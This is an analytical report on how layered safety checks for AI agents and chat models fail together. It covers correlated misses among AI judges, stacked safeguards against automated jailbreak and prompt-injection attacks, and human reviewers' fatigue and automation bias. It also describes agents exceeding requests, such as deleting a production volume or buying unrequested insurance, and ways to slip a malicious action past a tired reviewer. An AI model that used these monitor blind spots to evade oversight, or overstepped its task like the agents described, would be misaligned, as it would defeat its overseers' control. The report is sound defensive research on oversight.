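GPT-5.5 was the judge that answered "review" on 47 dangerous actions. None of the other checks did so on more than 17. Yang had no human reviewers in the test and therefore calculated every result twice, counting reviews first as catches and then as misses. The choice changed five findings:

| Finding | Reviews count as catches | Reviews count as misses |
|---|---|---|
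| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons on the independent set in which a rule–judge pair did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Additional catches by GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent independent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |

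Yang describes all five as reversals, although some are only reductions. In each case, GPT-5.5 looks better if its reviews count as catches. All four judges together then miss only 5 dangerous actions instead of 19. Most of the rules' advantage over a fourth judge also disappears, with the rules adding 31 catches to the groups of three judges and a fourth judge adding 21.

If a company's reviewers stop a share h of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 sends them, its effective miss rate is

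1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − h)

If reviewers stop half of them, this comes to 5.6%. The result also depends on what the system does when no reviewer answers. A design like Fokou's refuses the action, so an unanswered review is as safe as a block. If a system let the action run instead, the unanswered review would become a miss.

### Independence and its limits

Finding no clear correlation between the rules and the judges doesn't prove that their misses are independent. Yang tested independence with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one check misses an action when the other misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. A ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated, and a higher ratio means the checks tend to miss the same actions. A pair of checks passed only if the 90% confidence interval for its odds ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2.

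None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10. Three of the pairs had so few misses that they would have failed even with a measured odds ratio of exactly 1. All four passed an easier test, which required φ to be below 0.3. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though they clearly tended to miss the same actions, so Yang rejected the easier test, as the analysis plan required.

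Pooling the three sets may also make the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. The rules did worst on the held-out set, where most of the judges did comparatively well, which lowers the overall correlation. When Yang adjusted for which set each action came from, the odds ratios for the four rule–judge pairs rose to between 1.7 and 4.0. This suggests some overlap, though none of the four was statistically significant. The judges still had a strong tendency to miss the same actions as each other after this adjustment.

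Judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any judge to assess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because similar training gives the judges the same weaknesses. Choosing a differently trained model as the second judge could avoid weaknesses that come from training, but that model might still miss an action that gives no sign of danger.

To estimate how much difficulty contributed to shared misses, Yang scored each action by how many checks outside the pair missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the pairs' excess shared misses with reviews counted as catches, and 61.8% with reviews counted as misses. Adding the rules to the score reduced these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rules' misses contain little information about what judges find hard, so including them makes the score less precise.

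Alotaibi and Ahmed studied chat safeguards facing an adaptive attacker and attribute 71% to 83% of the association to difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and on the main dataset it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. The two studies measured different things, but questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

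Yang also checked whether disguised commands were a shared weakness. Two judges were less likely to miss the same action if its command was disguised. But no pair of judges both missed more than three disguised commands, which is too few to rule out that disguise modestly increases shared misses.

### When the model changes during the test

Yang requested Opus 5 for one of the judges, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, only the model name recorded with each call showed the change. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the held-out set and 32% in the internal set. A company that tests its judge without recording the model name could attribute one model's misses to another.

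Yang reran the three Claude judges with fixed versions. When reviews were counted as misses, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and pairs of a judge and the rules were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18, close to the original results.

The judges' error rates were much less stable. With reviews counted as catches, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions in the new run, compared with 38 in an older run that Yang had recorded as the same version. It also flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, up from 6. The two runs presented the actions differently, which may explain some of the change. So the finding that judges share more misses with each other than with the rules seems more reliable than any single judge's miss rate.

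### Tests on other data

Yang also tested whether the pattern held on RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky code. Of the 558 snippets that all the checks judged, the rules missed 77% and the three Claude judges each missed between 60% and 73%, counting reviews as misses.

Because the floors differ between pairs, Yang converted each score to a scale on which 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. Rule–judge pairs scored 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data but only 0.43 to 0.49 on RedCode-Exec, where pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but multiplying miss rates would have given a joint miss rate that was far too low. Much of the overlap between the rules and the judges seemed to come from the difficulty of the snippets, many of which may have had no signs of danger that any of the checks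 could detect.

No other team appears to have repeated Yang's experiment. The closest independent evidence comes from medicine. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct records of agents working with simulated patient files and planted one error in each copy, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test. A rule-based checker and six AI judges then looked for the 416 errors.

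The checker missed 29% of the errors, and a majority vote of the judges missed 13%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss the same error 3.8% of the time, and the observed rate was about 3%. Adding more judges helped much less. The study scored each judge by subtracting the share of correct records it flagged from the share of faulty records it flagged. The best judge scored 0.81 alone, and combining all six raised the score only to 0.85 because, according to Ghafouri, their errors "largely overlap".

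The results for each type of error show where the low joint miss rate came from:

| Type of planted error | Caught by the checker | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient or wrong dose | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
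| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |

For every error type except misreported values, either the checker or the judges caught every error. The checker had no rule for wrong medical codes, for example, but the judges recognised all of them. The roughly 12 errors that got past both must therefore all have been misreported values. In an exploratory review of 40 cases where a judge had called a record safe, nine of the judges' explanations mentioned that a value contradicted the patient's file.

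Ghafouri used a script to plant the errors. The checker could read the full patient record, so it had more information than Yang's pattern matching did. The study also can't show how often the checker raises false alarms, because all the correct records Ghafouri used had already passed the checker.

The joint miss rate of 3% also depends on how many errors of each type Ghafouri chose to plant. The checker and the judges together missed about a fifth of the misreported values. A company whose agent mostly misreports values would get much less protection from the same two checks.

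## How tests of single layers compare with tests of the whole pipeline

In Yang's test, the actions were fixed in advance, and no check changed the text that the others received. Even then, a check's own miss rate poorly predicted what it added to a stack. Real pipelines are harder to predict because an attacker can try again after a refusal, and some layers rewrite a prompt or change the model's instructions before the next layer runs. A company usually has test results for each layer and wants to use them to work out how much the whole pipeline lets through.

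Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether that works, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. Five can block a prompt. Two of these are text filters, one for improbable text and one for unusual tokens. Another two are probes, which read an early and a middle layer of the chat model. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. The other two safeguards change how the chat model responds. A safety prompt adds instructions that encourage it to refuse. A voting layer has it answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt, then returns an answer from the majority.

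Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attacker that had information about which safeguards it faced to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests. They ran the attack three times against each safeguard alone, against several stacks of safeguards, and against the model with no safeguards. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more readily.

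### Three meanings of "failing together"

Two layers can fail together in different senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three quantities:

1. Attack each layer separately. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
2. Give both layers the same prompt. Do both let it through?
3. Attack the assembled pipeline. How often does a harmful answer come out?

The formula for the joint miss rate requires the second quantity, but separate attacks on each layer provide only the first.

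Suppose an attacker wants a chat model to write a phishing email. One wording gets past a filter but would be blocked by a guard model, and another gets past the guard model but would be blocked by the filter. When the layers are tested separately, the request succeeds against each of them, even though neither wording gets past both.

The pipeline might still fail, because a third wording could get past both layers. It can also let through a request that every layer blocks when tested separately, for example if one layer rewrites the prompt into something the next one accepts. Neither of the first two quantities measures this.

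### Two attacks on a model with no safeguards

If the same requests succeed against two layers, the layers may share a weakness, or those requests may be easy to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore compared independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The average correlation (φ) between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62. Since the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, a request that succeeded in one run also succeeded in another about 90% of the time. No safeguard was involved, so this agreement must come from the requests, the model, the attack and the grading.

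The six safeguards other than the guard model form 15 pairs, whose φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair clearly exceeded the control, in which the three comparisons between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five pairs were above 0.62, the highest by 0.026. Without the control, the pairs' values would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

This means the experiment can't show that the safeguards' shared failures come from anything they have in common, but it doesn't make the safeguards independent. The guard model had a φ of at most 0.11 with each of the others, but mainly because it blocked almost everything and left few misses to compare.

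Alotaibi and Ahmed also adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. On Vicuna, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. On Llama 2, it fell from 0.285 to 0.187, or only 34%. A company therefore can't assume that difficulty explains a fixed share of its layers' shared failures.

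The Llama 2 figures are less reliable because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards. One repeat of an attack is evidently not enough to establish the control. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. After the third run, the control fell to 0.30, with individual comparisons between 0.17 and 0.50, and eight pairs exceeded it.

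### Layers that change nothing

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from the attacks on Vicuna. The filter for improbable text and the early probe blocked none of them, so φ was 1 both between the two safeguards and between each safeguard and the unprotected model. Their φ of 1 therefore does not by itself show a shared blind spot. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

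A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its outcomes had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was lower, at 0.52, because it stopped prompts that would have succeeded.

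Published safety figures often combine a guardrail's refusals with the model's own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two and found that the guardrail's share ranged from 0% to 99% across three settings that would have the same description in a results table. In one comparison, two guards seemed to perform about equally well, with 100 and 91 refusals per 100 responses, but the first guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals while the second produced none of its 91.

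Multiplying the miss rates of single layers can understate how often attacks get past the whole stack, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded on 65% to 75% of requests with any one of the six safeguards other than the guard model in place. The product of the six rates is 14%, but it counts the model's refusals six times. Six layers that did nothing would each show an attack success rate of 74%, and multiplying would predict 16% for the stack, although the true rate would still be 74%.

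If a test counts an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the harmful action, the agent's own caution inflates every layer's score. Running the same cases without the layers shows how much of the score is due to the agent.

### What got through the assembled stacks

A better prediction counts only the requests that succeeded against every layer in separate attacks. It allows for overlap between the layers and avoids multiplying. The table compares this prediction with attacks on the assembled stacks around Vicuna:

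| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Attack success with the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and voting layer | 59% | 66% | 65% |

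The stack of six layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the voting layer alone, which was less than half the predicted improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. In all five stacks without the guard model, significantly more attacks succeeded than predicted. In stacks with the guard model, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance probably explains a good part of it too. The prediction counts a request as stopped if even one of the separate attacks failed, including by chance. If two runs against the unprotected model each had a 74% success rate, with a φ of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on about 67% of requests. That is close to the prediction for three of the pairs, even though those runs involve no layers. The two text filters blocked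 almost nothing and didn't alter the prompt, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet their stack also let through about 7 percentage points more than predicted.

Either explanation makes the prediction too optimistic for a company facing real attackers. Attackers can also try more than once, and a request that fails in one attack on one layer may succeed in the next attack.

The six-layer stack on Llama 2 showed the same pattern. Attacks succeeded on 6.3% of requests, compared with the predicted 1.3%. The safety prompt alone did about as well as the whole stack, with attacks succeeding on 5.3%. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attempts succeeded, while the unprotected model had given a harmful answer in 14.7% of attempts.

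The low rates for the full stacks depend heavily on the guard model, and how well that model works depends on the attacker. Under the main attack on Vicuna, the guard model let through 3% of requests. Under a second type of attack, which made about one-thirtieth as many attempts, it let through 19%. The second attack succeeded on only 22% of requests with no safeguards, so the guard model, which had seemed to provide nearly all the protection, made little difference against it. The 2% for the full stack comes from the main attack and might not hold against the second.

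### Refusals that no single layer produced

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards around Vicuna on 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. With one safeguard at a time, the refusal rate ranged from 8% with each text filter to 39% with the safety prompt, and was 26% with the guard model. At least one of these single-layer tests produced a refusal for 60% of the requests.

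The assembled stack refused 83% of the requests. These were all the requests that at least one layer had refused alone, plus 23 that no layer had refused alone. The result was the same in all three runs.

A veto chain whose checks only return verdicts couldn't produce these additional refusals, so they must come from layers that do more. The safety prompt changes the model's instructions, and the voting layer changes the words it responds to. The model might answer a request after either change alone but refuse it after both. The guard model wasn't responsible, because a stack without it refused 82%. Testing a stack without the safety prompt or the voting layer would show more directly whether those two are the cause.

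The 60% figure accounts for the layers refusing many of the same requests. If their refusals had been independent, the expected total would have been 81%. A designer who compared the lists of refusals would therefore expect the overlap to spare users many interruptions, but none of that benefit remained in the assembled stack.

The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests (99.5%, against a predicted 90%), which came from a collection designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer refusals, because their requests are less likely to resemble harmful ones. With Llama 2, the stack refused every harmless request in both sets, but the unprotected model already refused half of the first set and 88% of the second.

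### Limits of the experiment

Both chat models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and neither acted as an agent. More capable models may respond better to several safeguards at once. The method also works only when some attacks succeed, so it would reveal less about a well-protected current system.

An AI grader decided which attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, most of them difficult cases, and counted 494 successes, compared with 402 under the automated grading. With the human labels, no pair of safeguards without the guard model exceeded the control, so the main conclusion about pairs doesn't depend on the grader.

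Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the layers in only one order, with the text filters first, followed by the probes, the guard model, the safety prompt and the voting layer. Some of these layers change what later ones read, so a different order would need its own test.

### When a layer changes what the next one reads

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences against planted instructions, both alone and in 52 ordered combinations of two to four. Their agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and carried out office, banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo.

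One four-layer stack marked untrusted text, cleaned it in two ways, and checked each proposed tool call. The agent completed 80% of harmless tasks without defences and between 58% and 73% with each layer alone. With all four layers together, it completed 5% (2 of 40). It would have completed about 40% if each layer had reduced the completion rate by the same proportion as it did alone. Chen and colleagues compared the 38 failures with runs of the separate layers and attributed 30 to interactions between layers.

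The order of the layers could decide whether a task succeeded. In one case, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. A marking layer added characters to the title, and a cleaning layer skipped very short texts. When marking came first, the added characters made the title long enough to clean, and the cleaning layer removed "Help" because it resembled an instruction. The agent then copied only "me". When cleaning came first, the agent copied the full title in all four runs.

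In another task, the marking layer changed a file's number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Each layer had worked as designed, and testing either one alone might never have revealed the problem.

Some of these failures can be repaired. When Chen and colleagues preserved information about where each piece of text came from, the four-layer stack completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and the fixed attacks still failed. The 5% also partly reflects how Gemini handled the altered text, since the original stack completed about half of the tasks when the agent ran on Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

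Adding a layer can let more attacks through. In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues added a third defence to a pair, and attack success rose from 2.1% to 10.0%. The effect of a whole stack can also depend on the model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) found that, in simulated control rooms, the same set of guardrails lowered attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points for agents running on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by about 10 points for those running on Claude Haiku 4.5. A vendor's result for one model could therefore mislead a company that uses another.

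### Attacks fitted to the whole stack

None of the 240 attempts with fixed attacks succeeded against the four-layer stack. But in those runs the agent also made no tool calls that could change anything, whether harmful or useful. The attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't do its job, so the result is weak evidence that the defences recognised them.

A much lighter, two-layer stack marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted which tools the agent could use. It completed 78% of harmless tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time. When Chen and colleagues fitted attacks to each complete stack, 8 out of 100 succeeded against the two-layer stack, the same number as against the four-layer stack, which had stopped every fixed attack. Against a third stack, the success rate was 0% for fixed attacks and 11% for fitted ones.

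He, Wei and colleagues found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that combinations of weak defences for image classifiers failed against an attacker who adapted to them. *STACK* (2026) reports that staged attacks on layered safeguards have also succeeded elsewhere.

### Where single-layer tests are a better guide

Results for separate layers are more useful when the layers only screen text and the attacks stay fixed. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defences for chat models. Two guards that screen the model's answers reduced attack success by 67% and 71% when used alone, leaving 33% and 29% of the original successes. Multiplying those shares gives an expected 10% or so for the two guards together. The pair actually left 16%, which is more than expected but well below what either guard left alone. Four such guards together left 12%.

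The strongest recommended pipeline combined guards on the prompt, a layer that rewrites the prompt, and guards on the answer, and it reduced attack success by 97%. On two newer models, the recommended combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100% while refusing only 1% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts. These results suggest that stacking layers can help without necessarily causing excessive refusals.

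However, Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against unprotected models and didn't adapt them to the defences. They also warn that a layer that rewrites prompts may change how a later guard behaves. The choice of layers may partly explain why their results differ from those for Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs, since most of the pairs that didn't help combined safeguards that each had little effect on the attacks.

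Token use can also be easy to predict from tests of single layers. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences for an agent's long-term memory on harmless conversations. Two added no tokens, and the others added 1.5% and 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%, exactly the sum, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the two defences that added no tokens never blocked anything, and the others intervened in only 0.4% and 2.2% of their decisions, so the four had few chances to interfere with one another.

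## What human review adds to automated checks

Many pipelines end with a human reviewer, who is not independent of the earlier checks. Those checks determine how many cases the reviewer gets, how many of those are real problems, and often what the reviewer already believes about them. A reviewer who gets hundreds of harmless requests a day, each labeled as probably safe, may add very little.

### One dangerous command each

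In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of Claude Code's subscription plans, it published a study of whether people approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

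The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those four numbers:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
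| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the person both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. On its own, the classifier missed 11.0%, so adding a person with a separate veto would have lowered the miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

People also caught a smaller share of the commands the classifier missed (5%) than of those it caught (15%). If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, not 6. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one command that both people and the classifier missed could explain much of the overlap.

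The person adds almost nothing in this pair. The pair scores 1.92 equivalent independent layers on Yang's measure, but the lowest possible score with such unequal miss rates is 1.88. The measure could therefore mislead a reader who takes 1.92 to mean almost two full layers.

How the two checks are connected matters far more than this small overlap. Suppose the person sees only the commands the classifier flagged and can release them. If people behaved as they did in the study, they would release 800 of the 937 flagged commands, and the pipeline would stop 13% of the dangerous commands instead of 89%. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for letting them release commands to be worth the risk.

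People also got worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of all permission prompts. The two groups differ, but 5% is close enough to 3% to suggest that tired reviewers barely distinguish dangerous commands from others.

### How far to trust the study

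Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People paid to finish a coding task also have little reason to stop and read. Developers guarding their own production systems might do much better.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Auto mode missed a larger share of real overeager actions, and most of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. Nobody has reported how well people would do on those cases. A developer who remembers which server holds the customer data might catch some dangerous actions that a classifier can't.

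Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

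The study compares auto mode with the way people ordinarily click to approve actions. In its earlier engineering article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Few people seem to work that way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### Other studies of people supervising agents

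Human reviewers performed better in independent studies than in Anthropic's, but still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group was asked about every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

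| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model filters the prompts | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's filter selected ten of the eighteen actions for human review, including all seven unrequested ones. People who saw only those ten were no stricter than people who saw all eighteen, so fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

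This is a weak test of fatigue because eighteen prompts is a short session and 39% of them were unrequested actions, so participants had little chance to get used to approving harmless ones. Whether an action goes too far also depends partly on personal preference. In the first group, 88% were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

Members of the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, but they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps simply being asked made them feel protected. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparing it with the other two groups is less reliable than comparing those two with each other.

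People reviewing finished work have similar trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete small tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

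Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a programmer had fixed the defect, but time spent was a better one. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only a handful of each. The group as a whole fixed 28% before seeing how their first three solutions had done and 51% afterwards, so companies may be able to improve reviews considerably by telling reviewers what they missed.

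### What the reviewer gets to see

Reviewers sometimes fail because the prompt doesn't give them enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

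*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more broadly that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An approval prompt for the PocketOS deletion might have shown a volume's identifier and a request to delete it. A reviewer would have needed to know that the volume held live data and that deleting it would also delete the backups.

Reviewers have to read whatever detail a prompt includes, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This takes few words and would distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting a database. The study also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because they may come from fatigue or delivery pressure. A system that learned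 its rules from such approvals would allow actions that reviewers had accepted only because they were tired or rushed.

Asking about larger decisions may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, so they evidently read the plans. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan because they would like a different design.

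*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain" and describes plan review and flags on irreversible actions among the alternatives. But a plan can't cover what the agent later improvises. No sensible plan for the PocketOS agent's staging work would have mentioned deleting a production volume, so plan review would have helped only if something had then stopped the agent from departing from the plan.

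### How the filter sets the reviewer's workload

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and a filter sends whatever it flags to a person. Claude Code's published error rates can stand in for two such filters: a sensitive one like its first stage alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) and a precise one like both stages together (0.4% and 17%). At two minutes a case, the reviewer's day looks like this:

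| | Sensitive filter | Precise filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | about 850 | about 41 |
| Reviewing time a day | 28 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Chance that a case is real | 1 in 910 | 1 in 49 |
| Dangerous actions a year that never reach the reviewer | 24 | 62 |

The sensitive filter needs three or four full-time reviewers. Each would read about 240 cases a day, at two minutes per case, and see a real one only about every four days. Two minutes is optimistic, given how long the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues took to find a defect.

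If reviewers were perfect, the sensitive filter would be safer because it sends them 93.4% of the dangerous actions, while the precise filter sends 83%. But 83 is 89% of 93.4, so the sensitive filter loses this advantage if its longer queue makes reviewers 11% less likely to stop a dangerous action that reaches them. In Anthropic's study, the fall from 17% to 5% was a relative drop of about 70%.

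At the testers' rates, neither arrangement works. Reviewers would stop about 50 of the year's 365 dangerous actions behind the precise filter and about 20 behind the sensitive one. If the precise filter blocked everything it flagged without human review, it would stop about 300, but it would also block 40 harmless actions a day. Claude Code does roughly this, and when it blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

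*Oversight Has a Capacity* models the same trade-off. It assumes a reviewer who makes no errors on the first C cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With C set at 25 and a test set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the guard then cleared some of them itself. The reviewer was simulated, and the result follows from the assumption about fatigue, but Anthropic's data suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, because real people missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

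An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends most routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard sends about a quarter of them, the attack fails until the number of harmless actions reaches about 100.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Rarity, as well as fatigue, is a problem in a queue where one case in 910 is real. People are more likely to miss rare things than common ones, even when they can look for as long as they like.

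Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening, so those seven were detectable.

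The usual explanation is that people become less willing to call an ambiguous case positive, and that they stop searching sooner. This is reasonable when false alarms cause problems and real cases are very rare. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but one might have expected radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

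The effect can be much larger at even lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but found those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. Dangerous actions make up 2% of the queue behind the precise filter, which is in the higher range, and 0.11% of the queue behind the sensitive filter, which is in the lower one. The game's percentages won't carry over, because the players weren't security reviewers and searching a picture differs from reading a command. If anything, the comparison makes the precise filter look too good, because the game's rates are for single items, and any one kind of dangerous action would make up less than 2% of the queue.

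Unlike some other experiments, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some dangerous commands are also easy to recognise, so rarity may have less effect on how often reviewers miss them.

Most remedies have disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to add short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. A similar burst helped newly trained airport screeners, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They looked at five sets of bags, of which only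 the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set and kept some of the improvement on the fifth.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, which makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in agents' output. In the 850-case queue, about eight planted cases a day would raise the share of dangerous-looking cases to 1% and add 16 minutes of work.

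The planted cases need to be varied. The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that test cases with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target that appeared in them, so a reviewer who practises on planted deletions may get no better at spotting data theft. Planting cases also isn't obviously better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases didn't improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

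All this favours putting the human reviewer after a precise filter, where real cases are common enough to keep the reviewer alert. This also lets designers measure the last layer's miss rate, which almost nobody otherwise knows.

### When the machine answers first

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict before looking at the action does not give an independent opinion. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such verdicts automation bias, and the clearest measurement of it again comes from mammography.

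*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

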